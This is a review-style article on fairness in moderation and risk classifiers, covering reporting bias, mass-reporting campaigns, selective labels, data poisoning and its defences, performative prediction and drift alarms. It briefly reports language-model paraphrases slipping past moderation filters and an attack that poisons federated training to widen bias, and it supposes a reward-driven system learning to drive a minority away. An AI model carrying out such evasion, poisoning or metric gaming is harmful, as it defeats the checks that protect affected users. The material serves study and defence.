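Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four services and found the largest gaps between groups for comments about sexual orientation. They compared the share of comments each service flagged, not its error rates, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how toxic the comments were. When they had a language model paraphrase comments, three of the services passed most of the ones they had previously flagged. The audit didn't test whether reducing the gaps would affect evasion, or vice versa.

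### Does tightening a filter hurt people who write differently?

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that because filters learn what harmful text looks like instead of what it does, they both miss harm in unfamiliar forms and flag innocent text that shares the familiar ones. If a platform made such a filter more sensitive without giving it examples of ordinary speech in a dialect, the filter would silence more of that dialect's speakers. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it may depend on how a platform tightens its filter.

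The simplest way to catch more evasive messages is to lower the classifier's threshold. How much this raises a group's false positive rate depends on what share of its harmless messages score just below the old threshold. Suppose 2% of harmless messages in standard English score above 0.8 and another 1% score between 0.7 and 0.8, while in a dialect 6% score above 0.8 and another 6% score between 0.7 and 0.8. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the false positive rate from 2% to 3% in standard English, but from 6% to 12% in the dialect.

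Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 20,000 tweets through toxic-bert, a widely used open model. Tweets in African American English scored 0.28 for toxicity on average, compared with 0.15 for tweets in standard English, and the model flagged more of them at every threshold except the extremes. But Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so some of the difference may reflect real abuse.

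Meta lowered its thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, after violent images surged on its platforms following the attacks of 7 October 2023. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a December 2023 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explains that this made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts but more likely to remove acceptable ones. Meta's systems wrongly removed, for example, a video of injured and dead people, including children, outside a hospital in Gaza. The case shows the trade-off on a real platform, but the decision doesn't include error rates for different groups, and Meta was responding to a surge in violent posts, not to people disguising their posts.

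A platform can instead train its filter to recognise disguised text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter built partly for this purpose. It flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in their original form and 13.9%, over eight times as many, after the researchers had altered them with tricks such as typing in the wrong keyboard layout. The altered requests weren't in a dialect, however, and the figures don't show whether training on disguised text raised the filter's error rate.

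Other filters avoid this kind of error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless requests that contain words typical of attacks on AI systems. A filter called Granite flagged 1.8% of requests with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), training on disguised Korean text improved detection of disguised abuse without making the model worse on plain text. However, average performance on plain text could stay the same even if the model became worse on one dialect.

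None of these studies measured false positives for different dialects before and after a platform tightened a filter against disguised abuse, so it is an inference that tightening causes more false positives for dialect speakers. The inference is strong when the platform lowers its threshold, because a dialect whose harmless messages already get higher scores will usually have more of them just below the old threshold. It is weaker when the platform retrains the filter, because the training data can include harmless dialect messages along with the disguised abuse, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues a small number of them was enough.

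## False reports, missing labels and poisoned training data

Retraining makes a filter fairer only if the new examples have the right labels. Platforms and banks take many of their labels from users' complaints and from their own past decisions, and both can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Someone may also corrupt the data on purpose. A fairness check may not reveal these errors, because it usually relies on the same labels.

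### From a click to a training label

A user who objects to a post clicks "report" and picks a reason from the platform's list. Reviewers or automated tools then look at the post and may remove it or suspend the account (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023, *Cleaning Up the Streets*). Platforms also use reports to improve their algorithms' training, according to *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint, Theocharis and colleagues, 2026). They can train the next classifier on removed posts as examples of abuse and unreported posts as examples of harmless speech.

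Even perfect reviewers can't correct the labels on abuse that nobody reports. Suppose readers report 60% of the abuse aimed at one group and 40% of the abuse aimed at another, and reviewers judge every report correctly. If the platform treats unreported posts as harmless, the training data will mislabel 40% of the abuse against the first group and 60% of the abuse against the second. The next classifier will probably protect the second group less well.

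In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on people reporting less serious violations before it takes action.

### Bias among ordinary users

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, tested whether people report abuse of their own side more readily than abuse of the other side. In five experiments in 2023, Americans read 48 mock comments below a news story, half abusive and half mildly critical, and flagged any they would normally report. Each person saw comments about only one side of a dispute in the first four experiments, and about both sides in the fifth.

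| Dispute | Participants | Abuse flagged (of own side / of other side) | Mild criticism flagged (of own side / of other side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 316 | 50.5% / 43.8% | 2.0% / 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% / 49.4% | 2.8% / 0.4% |
| Climate change | 320 | 56.5% / 48.6% | 4.6% / 0.5% |
| Abortion | 319 | 65.4% / 53.7% | 5.0% / 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides shown | 310 | 60.4% / 56.6% | 4.5% / 2.5% |

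People flagged abuse aimed at their own side 4 to 12 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 7% to 22%. The paper's abstract describes them as 17% to 63% more likely to flag it, but those figures compare odds. In the political experiment, only Republicans showed this bias.

The bias was proportionally much larger for mild criticism, which nobody should have flagged. In the first four experiments, people flagged criticism of their own side four to nine times as often as criticism of the other side. The flagging rates were low, but ordinary criticism is probably far more common online than abuse. If a feed had 20 critical comments for every abusive one, flagging 5% of the critical comments would produce more false reports than true ones.

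If the audience were evenly divided, much of this bias would cancel out, because each side would over-report attacks on itself. But if 80% of readers belonged to one side and everyone behaved as in the first abortion experiment, readers would flag 63% of the abuse aimed at the majority and 56% of the abuse aimed at the minority. They would also wrongly flag 4.2% of mild criticism of the majority and 1.8% of mild criticism of the minority.

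People who report content may well be unrepresentative of the wider population. Quint and colleagues surveyed 699 people who had reported possibly illegal content to REspect!, a German organisation, and compared them with 1,353 people from a sample designed to approximate the German population. The reporters were older, better educated, more often men and markedly more left-wing. Platforms must prioritise reports from REspect! because it is a "trusted flagger" under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

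An unrepresentative group can still report accurately, and most of these people gave civic reasons for reporting. They may also differ from people who complain directly to a platform. About a third of Germans have done that, while only about 5% report through outside organisations. The experiments are also limited because participants were paid, saw a simple imitation of a social media feed and had just read instructions about flagging.

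### Organised campaigns

Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its reporting tools to get accounts or posts "incorrectly taken down". The participants know the complaints are false or don't care whether they are.

Meta has disclosed some cases. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual critics of the government. It mainly used authentic and duplicate accounts, so a platform that looked only for fake identities would have missed much of it. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* reports that Hanoi blamed "anti-state" elements. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a network linked to the Bolivian government that combined fake accounts with mass reporting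 of its opponents.

Ordinary users do this too, not just governments. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver cite a study of Chinese celebrities' fans, who openly organised on the social network Weibo to report posts that criticised their idols.

A large number of reports is strong evidence of abuse only if people decide independently to report. Suppose each reader flags 50% of abusive posts and 2% of harmless ones. One report then multiplies the odds that a post is abusive by 25, and two independent reports multiply them by 625. If the second person reports only because the first one asked, the second report adds no evidence. A platform that removes posts after a fixed number of reports therefore gives organised groups an advantage over people who report on their own.

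Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed social media creators who had experienced mass reporting, which can lead to takedowns and account bans. The attacks left these creators with few sources of help and restricted their access to the platform's own support. The interviews show how the attacks affect people who depend on their accounts, but not how common the attacks are, because Meisner selected creators who had experienced one.

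Meta's disclosures also don't show how common mass reporting is. They cover networks that the company caught, and Gleicher's announcement doesn't give the number of targets who lost their accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has no section on mass reporting. Mass reporting may have declined, or Meta may just have chosen to write about other threats.

### Judging the reporter and hearing the accused

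One remedy is to give more weight to reports from people whose past reports were accurate. Moderators already do something similar informally. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that an account's age and reporting history help moderators judge its credibility.

Weighting reports by each reporter's record would weaken a campaign run from new accounts, but the platform would have to link each report to an identity, which may put off people who fear retaliation. Someone reporting abuse for the first time has no record, while an attacker can build a good one by reporting obvious spam. The record also depends on the platform's own judgements, so if moderators favour one side, people who share their bias will look like the most reliable reporters.

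Another remedy is to let the accused respond, as courts do, which could expose a false complaint before it becomes a label. But the accused might work out who complained and retaliate, and a platform can do little to stop someone who can open a new account. Wang and colleagues therefore chose not to rely on the accused to prevent abuse of the system. They do suggest telling reported users more about the case when this is unlikely to reveal who complained.

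The researchers also propose that platforms verify private messages themselves, because a user can fake a screenshot by copying someone's name and picture. These ideas come from legal research and interviews with five moderators and seven users of the chat service Discord, and the researchers haven't shown that they reduce false reports. Making reporting take more effort could also discourage real victims, since almost half of people who experience harassment already choose not to report it.

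Enock and colleagues' results suggest an easier measure, which is to show reviewers attacks on both sides. In the two abortion experiments, the gap in flagged abuse was 12 points when people saw attacks on one side and 4 points when they saw attacks on both. Professional reviewers who see abuse of many groups may therefore be less biased than ordinary users, though these experiments didn't include any professionals.

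### When a bank never learns that it was wrong

In fraud detection, labels are missing for the applicants the filter rejected. A bank eventually finds out whether a customer is a fraudster, but only if it opened the account. This is the selective labels problem, in which the true outcome is seen only for cases the classifier decided one way.

According to Pombal and colleagues, it is common practice to fill in the missing labels by recording blocked applications as fraud, then train the next model on them. Every false positive then becomes a wrong label.

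These errors can add up quickly because fraud is rare. Suppose 10,000 honest people and 100 fraudsters apply each month. A filter with a false positive rate of 5% blocks 500 honest people and, say, 80 fraudsters. The bank records all 580 as fraud and later discovers the 20 fraudsters it missed. Its records then list 600 people as fraudsters, 500 of whom are honest.

The bank trains a new model on these records and sets the threshold so that the false positive rate is again 5%. Suppose the next month's applicants are similar, and the model blocks the same kinds of people as before. The bank doesn't count the 500 honest people among them as errors, because such people are labeled as fraudsters in its records, so the model can also block 5% of the other 9,500 honest applicants, or 475 people. The real false positive rate is now 9.75%, but the bank's records still show 5%. If this continues,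 the real rate is 14.3% in the third month and 18.5% in the fourth.

Pombal and colleagues tested this process on the bank applications from their experiment with adaptive fraudsters. They began with three months of data for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing, and moved forward a month at a time over four steps. At each step, they trained a new model on records in which every application blocked by earlier models was labeled as fraud. They also had the true labels, so they could calculate the real error rates.

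By the last step, the real false positive rate for older applicants had risen to about 30%, while an operator using the bank's records would have believed it was 5%. The gap between older and younger applicants also widened. This happened without fraudsters changing tactics or anyone lying. However, the retraining was a simulation, and a bank that investigated blocked applications instead of assuming they were all fraudulent should accumulate fewer wrong labels.

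### Why separate thresholds didn't help

The researchers repeated the experiment with a standard fairness remedy that sets a separate threshold for each age group to equalise false positive rates. The groups' real false positive rates still tended to move apart as wrong labels accumulated.

For example, suppose earlier models blocked 20% of honest older applicants and 5% of honest younger ones, and the bank recorded everyone they blocked as a fraudster. The bank now sets each group's threshold so that a new model blocks 5% of the people recorded as honest. If the new model also blocks the kinds of people the earlier models blocked, it blocks 24% of honest older applicants (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%) and 9.75% of honest younger ones. In the bank's records, both rates are 5%, because the honest people blocked earlier are counted as fraudsters.

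Discarding the oldest training data, which many companies do to save storage and computing power, seemed to bring the believed and real false positive rates closer together, but it widened the difference between age groups.

A bank could get better labels by approving a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise block. In the first month of the earlier example, approving 5% of the 580 blocked applications would let in about 4 fraudsters and 25 honest customers. The bank would lose some money to the fraudsters but learn that most of the people it blocks are honest. Pombal and colleagues didn't test this. Letting through a random sample would be much harder to justify for a filter that blocks violent threats.

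### Deliberate poisoning

A campaign of false reports can corrupt training data as a side effect. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training records to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants.

Researchers described attacks on fairness in 2020 and 2021. These attacks aim to widen the gap between groups while keeping overall accuracy high, so an operator who checks only accuracy sees nothing wrong. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) tested a newer attack on four types of model, using three datasets on credit, drug use and reoffending. It measured the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate, and used the larger of the two.

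The gap grew by 16 to 83 percentage points, but these results required as many poisoned records as clean ones. Accuracy also fell by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve combinations, which an operator would probably notice. In the twelfth, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the gap also grew the least, by 16 points.

Attacks may be easier when several organisations train a model together. In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Banks can use this to build a shared model without showing one another their customers' data, but the server can't inspect the data either. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* that a single malicious participant could increase measured bias by up to 90% while the shared model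 stayed accurate.

### Defences, and what they do to minorities

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose giving less influence to participants whose models are less fair. Each participant reports F, the difference between groups' true positive rates under its own model. The server then weights its contribution in proportion to

η − F,

where η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose η is 1.01, two honest participants have gaps of 0.1, and an attacker has a gap of 0.6. The weights are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.41, which gives the attacker 18% of the total influence instead of a third.

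The researchers prove that a participant's influence always falls as its reported gap grows, as long as the others' gaps stay the same, but never reaches zero. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, the method gave an attacker that stayed within 4 points of normal accuracy 41% to 54% less influence than equal weighting did.

But the proof assumes that every participant, including the attacker, reports its gap honestly. A malicious bank could claim a gap of zero and keep its full influence. The method also does little if the honest participants' models are already unfair. If their gaps were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the attacker in the example would keep 29% of the influence. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also note that they haven't compared their method with FairTrade, an existing method that held the gap to 0.049 in Kasyap and colleagues' tests with one attacker, while another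 fairness method had a gap of 0.442.

In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the server checks each contribution instead of relying on participants' honesty. It combines a small set of clean data with synthetic records, and uses them to measure how fair each contribution is and how far it departs from a trusted model. It leaves out contributions that score too low. Li and colleagues report that this preserved accuracy and fairness against attackers who targeted both at once, while existing defences failed. However, the server must first obtain clean data, with enough from every group.

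Other defences remove unusual records, which can hurt small groups. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested one such defence, EPIc, on two sets of images. Poisoned images and images from small groups are both rare and hard for a model to learn, so the defence removed most of both. Accuracy on the group the model classified worst was 3 to 14 percentage points lower than when the researchers stopped the defence from removing the rarest groups' images. In photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rarest group, it was 41% rather than 55%, while overall accuracy was 94% in both cases.

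Methods that give rare examples more weight, to help small groups, had the opposite problem because they also gave the poisoned images more weight. On the celebrity photographs, one attack succeeded 98% of the time with such a method, but less than 1% of the time when the researchers kept the method from giving the poisoned images extra weight. Combining the two kinds of method didn't resolve the conflict. The defence widened a gap between groups, even though the attacks aimed only to cause particular mistakes.

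Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a carefully balanced set of clean examples might help a defence tell poisoned data from minority data, though collecting one may be difficult. A defence can also judge data by its source. Meta excludes content from known influence operations and espionage-linked sources when it trains its AI models, partly to keep harmful biases out. Filtering by source doesn't depend on whether a record looks unusual, so it needn't remove small groups' data, but it can't stop an attacker Meta hasn't yet identified.

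## Why fairness measured before deployment drifts after it

Fairness figures can become wrong even when every label is correct and nobody attacks the training data, because using a model changes the data it is applied to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction.

### A model that changes its own data

Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows once an institution deploys that model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

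PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training ignores the effect on the data, so in practice institutions deploy a model, collect new data, retrain and repeat. A model is a stable point if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, meaning no other model does better on that data.

Suppose a credit card company predicts the same monthly spending, θ thousand dollars, for every customer. A higher prediction brings a higher credit limit, and people with higher limits spend more. Before deployment, two groups of equal size both spend 1 thousand dollars on average. After deployment, the averages become 1 + 0.5θ in Group A and 1 + 0.2θ in Group B. The company measures loss by squared error, so its best prediction is always the overall average in its latest data.

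| Prediction | Average in A | Average in B | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, on the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00, after deployment | 1.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1.35, after one retraining | 1.68 | 1.27 | −0.33 | +0.08 |
| 1.47, after two | 1.74 | 1.29 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| 1.54, the stable point | 1.77 | 1.31 | −0.23 | +0.23 |

Retraining settles where θ = 1 + 0.35θ, so θ = 1/0.65, or about 1.54. A model with no group error in training now underrates Group A by 0.23 and overrates Group B by 0.23, and more retraining won't change that. Retraining reduced the overall error but widened the gap between the groups' errors from 0.30 to 0.46.

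### When retraining settles, and where

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the population's sensitivity, or how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. For squared error in the example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The average response of 0.35 satisfies this condition, and each retraining leaves 35% of the remaining distance to the stable point. If the groups' responses were 1.5 and 0.7 instead, the average would be 1.1 and the predictions would grow without limit, from 1 to 2.1 to 3.31 and beyond.

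Retraining can also make a model alternate between predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a navigation service puts its chance of congestion at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. A prediction of 100% empties the road, so the retrained model predicts 0%, which fills it again. No single prediction is stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes Farina and Perdomo's solution, in which the operator switches at random among several models. The service could predict 50% on half of the days and slightly less on the others. The road would then be congested half the time, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on the same days. Farina and Perdomo proved that such stable mixtures exist however the population responds.

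A stable point is not necessarily the best model. In the card example, performative risk is lowest at θ = 1.46, where the average squared error is 0.051, compared with 0.053 at the stable point. The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it must be small when the population responds weakly and the loss is well behaved.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that with a stronger response, retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose a shop chooses an amount of advertising θ. It earns zθ when demand is z and pays ½θ² for the advertising, which creates demand of 0.75θ. If the shop treats last month's demand as fixed, it will set θ equal to that demand. Starting from 1, it cuts its advertising to 0.75, then 0.56, and so on toward zero, where it earns no profit. Staying at 1 would have earned it 0.25 every month. The response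 of 0.75 satisfies the condition for convergence, so the shop would see its model settle and might take that as a good sign.

An operator can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that to check whether the model is the best one, the operator must compare it with every other model, each on the data that model would produce. Methods that continually correct a model's predictions against incoming outcomes don't solve this problem, because they lead to stability and not to the lowest performative risk, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

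Neither kind of model is guaranteed to be fair. At θ = 1.46, the card company underrates Group A by 0.27 and overrates Group B by 0.17. It could remove both errors by predicting separately for each group, and the predictions would settle at 2 for A and 1.25 for B. These accurate predictions would make the groups more unequal, widening the gap between them from 0.46 to 0.75, even though the groups started out equal.

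### Which fairness measures change

Fairness can drift even if nobody games the model and the applicants stay the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) studies a fixed population in which only the institution's decisions change. As with the hospital model that prompts follow-up care, the predictions stay the same but the outcomes change, so any fairness measure that compares them can change too.

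In one of their simulations, a classifier predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners within a certain time. It uses only income, which is lower on average in one group. Lenders at first approve 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones. Without a loan, 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones become homeowners, and a loan multiplies the odds by ten. These figures imply that the classifier is right about 55% of the low-income applicants it predicts won't become homeowners, whichever group they belong to. If lenders then use its predictions to help the poorer group and approve 80% of that group's low-income applicants, the classifier is right about only 29% of them, and still about 55% in the other group. It has become unfair as measured by predictive values because the extra loans helped more of the poorer group become homeowners.

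Error rates can drift in the same way. Mishler and Dalmasso also simulate a predictor that uses a feature unrelated to anything else and labels 31% of applicants positive, regardless of group or outcome. If a positive prediction multiplies the poorer group's odds of getting a loan by ten, that group's false positive rate falls from 31% to about 19% and its false negative rate from 69% to about 66%. The predictor becomes more accurate for that group, but the groups' error rates are no longer equal.

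Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so they stay the same if the population does. Counterfactual measures also stay the same, because they replace the actual outcome with what would have happened under one fixed decision, such as no treatment, and a change in decisions can't affect that. But nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. An analyst has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong if the records omit something that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

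*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) adds conditions for two other kinds of fairness to hold after deployment. Individual fairness (treating similar people alike) holds as long as the measure of similarity stays the same. Causal fairness, which allows group membership to affect a prediction only through approved routes such as relevant qualifications, holds as long as the causal structure behind the prediction stays the same.

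| Measure | Stays the same after deployment if |
|---|---|
| Selection rates | each group's features stay the same |
| True and false positive rates, predictive values | features and outcomes both stay the same |
| Counterfactual versions of those rates | features and the outcomes under the fixed decision stay the same |
| Individual fairness | the measure of similarity stays the same |
| Causal fairness | the causal structure behind the prediction stays the same |

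Zezulka and Genin describe drift in error rates as practically certain. Mishler and Dalmasso show only that these rates may drift apart, depending on how decisions change in each group.

Gaming can break every condition in the table. Selection rates change when more people in one group than in another alter their features, even though Mishler and Dalmasso found them stable in a fixed population. Gaming can also undermine individual fairness. If a school counts the books in children's homes and some parents buy books that nobody reads, the school can still treat children with the same number of books alike, but its measure of similarity no longer means what it did.

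### When retraining drives a group away

People can also respond by leaving. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that makes one prediction for everyone. The correct value is 1 for 70% of its users and 0 for the other 30%. The best single prediction is 0.7, which gives the majority a squared error of 0.09 and the minority 0.49. Users drift away from a service that serves them badly, so the majority's share rises to 74%. The next prediction is closer to 1, which drives away more of the minority, and after about six rounds none are left. A fairness check would then find no errors, because the users the service had served badly are no longer there to be counted.

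In another example, people change their features instead of leaving. Both groups have the same abilities, but members of the majority can raise their scores much more easily. Retraining settles on a threshold of 0.625, which correctly classifies everyone in the majority and 88% of the minority. This threshold favours the majority because 70% of the cases come from that group.

The usual remedies add a fairness penalty to the loss or give more weight to whichever group is doing worse. Jin and colleagues show that these can stop retraining from settling. In one case, a model estimates the average of two groups whose values are 1 and −1, and the share of each group depends on the last estimate. At an estimate of 0.2, the second group has the larger error, so the method gives it more weight and the estimate moves to −0.2. Now the first group has the larger error, so the estimate returns to 0.2,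 and it keeps alternating between the two values forever.

Their main remedy is a different penalty. With p for a group's share of the population and L for its average loss, retraining minimises

sum over groups of p × (L + ρL²).

This gives extra weight to a group with a high loss, and the weight changes smoothly with the loss. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with this penalty converges to a unique stable point if the population isn't too sensitive to the model. A stronger penalty requires a less sensitive population. They also prove that a stronger penalty never widens the gap in losses, but only when there are two groups, their sizes depend on their losses, and the majority always has the lower loss.

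In the example of the service that loses its users, the penalty would make the minority shrink more slowly, but the minority would still disappear. However large ρ is, the first prediction falls only from 0.70 to 0.57, which still suits the majority better. This doesn't contradict the proof, because group sizes in the example depend too strongly on their previous values to meet its conditions.

The penalty would not change anything for the card company either. At the stable point, the two groups' errors are equal in size but opposite in direction, so their squared losses are equal and there is no difference to penalize. A company that compared only losses would conclude that it was treating the groups equally.

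Jin and colleagues tested three versions of their remedy on credit records, simulating changes in people's features and participation. The gap in losses between age groups started at about 0.047. Two versions barely changed it, while the third, which penalises large individual losses and doesn't require data on anyone's group, reduced it to roughly 0.03. The theory doesn't cover loss functions with several separate low points, which are normal in neural networks, though the penalty also improved fairness in a test with a neural network.

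### Change from the model and change from outside

So far, every change in the data has come from the model. In practice, wages, prices and seasons change the data too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change. At time t, the data follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is the part of the data the model doesn't affect and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. If α_t is 0, the model determines everything, as in the original theory. If it is 1, the model has no influence.

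Outside change weakens the feedback, so retraining can cope with a more sensitive population. In the card example, if half of the data came from outside, each retraining would leave 17.5% of the distance to the stable point instead of 35%. But outside change also moves the stable point. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining is limited by how far the model starts from the stable point and how far that point moves afterwards. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but may work badly when they change quickly and unpredictably.

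An operator who sees only the total change can easily choose the wrong correction. Suppose the card company predicts 1 and then finds that average spending is 1.35. If prices have risen, a new prediction of 1.35 will be correct. If higher credit limits caused the increase, the same prediction will raise spending to 1.47, and the company would have done better to anticipate how customers would respond and predict 1.54. But if prices caused the increase, a prediction of 1.54 would be too high by 0.19.

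The same problem arises with a gap between groups. If spending is 1.5 in Group A and 1.2 in Group B, A could be responding more to higher limits, or its members could have got a pay rise. Changing how the company sets limits would narrow the gap only if the limits had caused it.

The company could find out by keeping a random sample of customers on their old limits. If their spending rose as much as everyone else's, the cause would probably lie outside the model. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that make small, deliberate changes to the deployed model to learn how the population responds. Such experiments give some people a worse model than the operator could have offered. They are also harder to interpret if people learn from one another, because the comparison group may then change too.

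### Alarms on classifier scores

Outcomes may take months to arrive, so an operator may want an alarm that doesn't depend on them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this kind of alarm on classifiers that screen requests to language models. The alarm stores an early sample of the classifier's scores and compares it with the latest 100 or 200. For every possible score, it calculates the share of cases at or below that score in each sample, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. It goes off when this difference is larger than almost any seen in trial runs without a shift.

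Leong ran 800 tests, covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the shift began and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. With samples of 100, the alarm took about 40 requests on average to go off. However, the shifts were large and obvious, from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones. The tests measured whether the alarm detected a change in scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate.

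False alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied, realistic traffic, unless Leong reset the alarm using a representative sample. The automatic correction that followed an alarm was even less reliable. It was meant to restore coverage (the share of cases in which the system's set of plausible labels includes the true one) by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the step that measured resemblance separated old requests from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old example the same minimum weight, and the correction did nothing, without producing an error message. Simplifying the data before this step raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong tested this on only one kind of shift.

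These alarms need a good sample of normal traffic but no knowledge of how people respond, so they are easy to adopt. Without that knowledge, though, they can't show an operator why the scores changed. They would miss the drift that Mishler and Dalmasso describe, in which outcomes change while the scores stay the same. The card company's alarm wouldn't go off either, because its model gives everyone the same prediction however much their spending changes.

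An alarm that monitors everyone's scores together can also miss a change in a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the traffic, even a complete change in its scores moves the overall shares by at most 10 percentage points. With two samples of 100, chance often produces a difference that large. Separate alarms for each group would help, but the operator would need to know which group each person belongs to and wait longer to collect enough cases from small groups.

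### Forecasting the effects before release

An operator can also try to predict the drift. Zezulka and Genin argue that a fairness review should forecast how a policy will change real inequalities, because a model's predictions alone can't show this. Their example is a model that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. In their imaginary population, 56% of women and 44% of everyone else do, a gap of 12 points. An employment service has training places for 40% of people. If it gives them to those at the highest risk, the gap falls to 4 points. If it gives them to people at medium risk, on the theory that the others will find work anyway or are beyond help, the gap grows to 17. Both policies use the same model, so no fairness check on its predictions could distinguish them.

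*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) later applied the method to real Swiss records. In the data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. The paper simulated a policy that gave programme places to the people at highest risk and matched each person with the most effective programme available. The gap fell to 3.2 points with an ordinary model but rose to 4.1 with a model constrained to have more equal true positive rates. The constraint brought women's predicted risks closer to men's, so women got fewer of the useful places. With five times as many places, the gap was 0.9 points with the ordinary model and 3.0 with the constrained one.

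The forecast combines three things for each group: how common each set of features is, how people with those features fared in each programme before, and which programme the new policy would give them. The first two come from the records.

This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both past decisions and outcomes, and if the new policy makes only kinds of decisions that have occurred before. The programmes must also stay as effective as they were, which they may not if training helps some people get jobs at the expense of others. Finally, people's features must stay the same. Zezulka and Genin consider this assumption reasonable for an employment service, but it excludes cases where people game the model. A lender whose applicants respond to its model would also need to know how each group responds, which its records won't show if it has never used such a model.

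An institution that knows enough about how people respond to its model might even use their responses to improve fairness. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun develop methods for achieving stronger group fairness this way. Jin and colleagues object that these methods require full knowledge of how a model causes the data to change.

### Reinforcement learning for long-term fairness

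Retraining looks only at the latest data, and a forecast usually compares a few policies. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that earns the highest total reward over many steps. For a classifier, each step would be the deployment of a model, and the reward could combine accuracy with fairness. The method suits populations where a model's effect depends on what earlier models did. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. One reason to plan ahead is that, in simulation studies that Zezulka and Genin review, rules that enforced fairness at every step didn't guarantee it over time and sometimes increased inequality.

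Reinforcement learning needs more information about the population than the other methods do, because it has to learn how people will respond to a series of models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that an operator who can simulate the response in enough detail can train a model without involving real people. The result will be only as good as the simulation. Without a simulation, the operator has to try out policies on real applicants, some of whom will suffer from the bad ones, and may wait months or years to see the effects of each.

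To keep a minority from leaving, the operator must also choose a reward that counts the people who have left. In the example of the service that lost its minority, predicting 0.5 would give both groups a squared error of 0.25 in every round, so neither group would have worse service as a reason to leave. If the service retrained as usual, its average error would start at 0.21 and fall to zero once the minority had gone. A system rewarded only for accuracy on current users would therefore learn to drive the minority away, and planning further ahead would strengthen that incentive.

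## When people really change, and what that does to gaps between groups

Data can also drift because people have really changed. A rule may lead them to improve, and getting a loan, a job or a school place may change them too. These changes alter base rates, so they can widen a gap between groups or close one that no threshold would close.

### Studying or cheating

Whether people improve or game a rule depends partly on the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework score alone.

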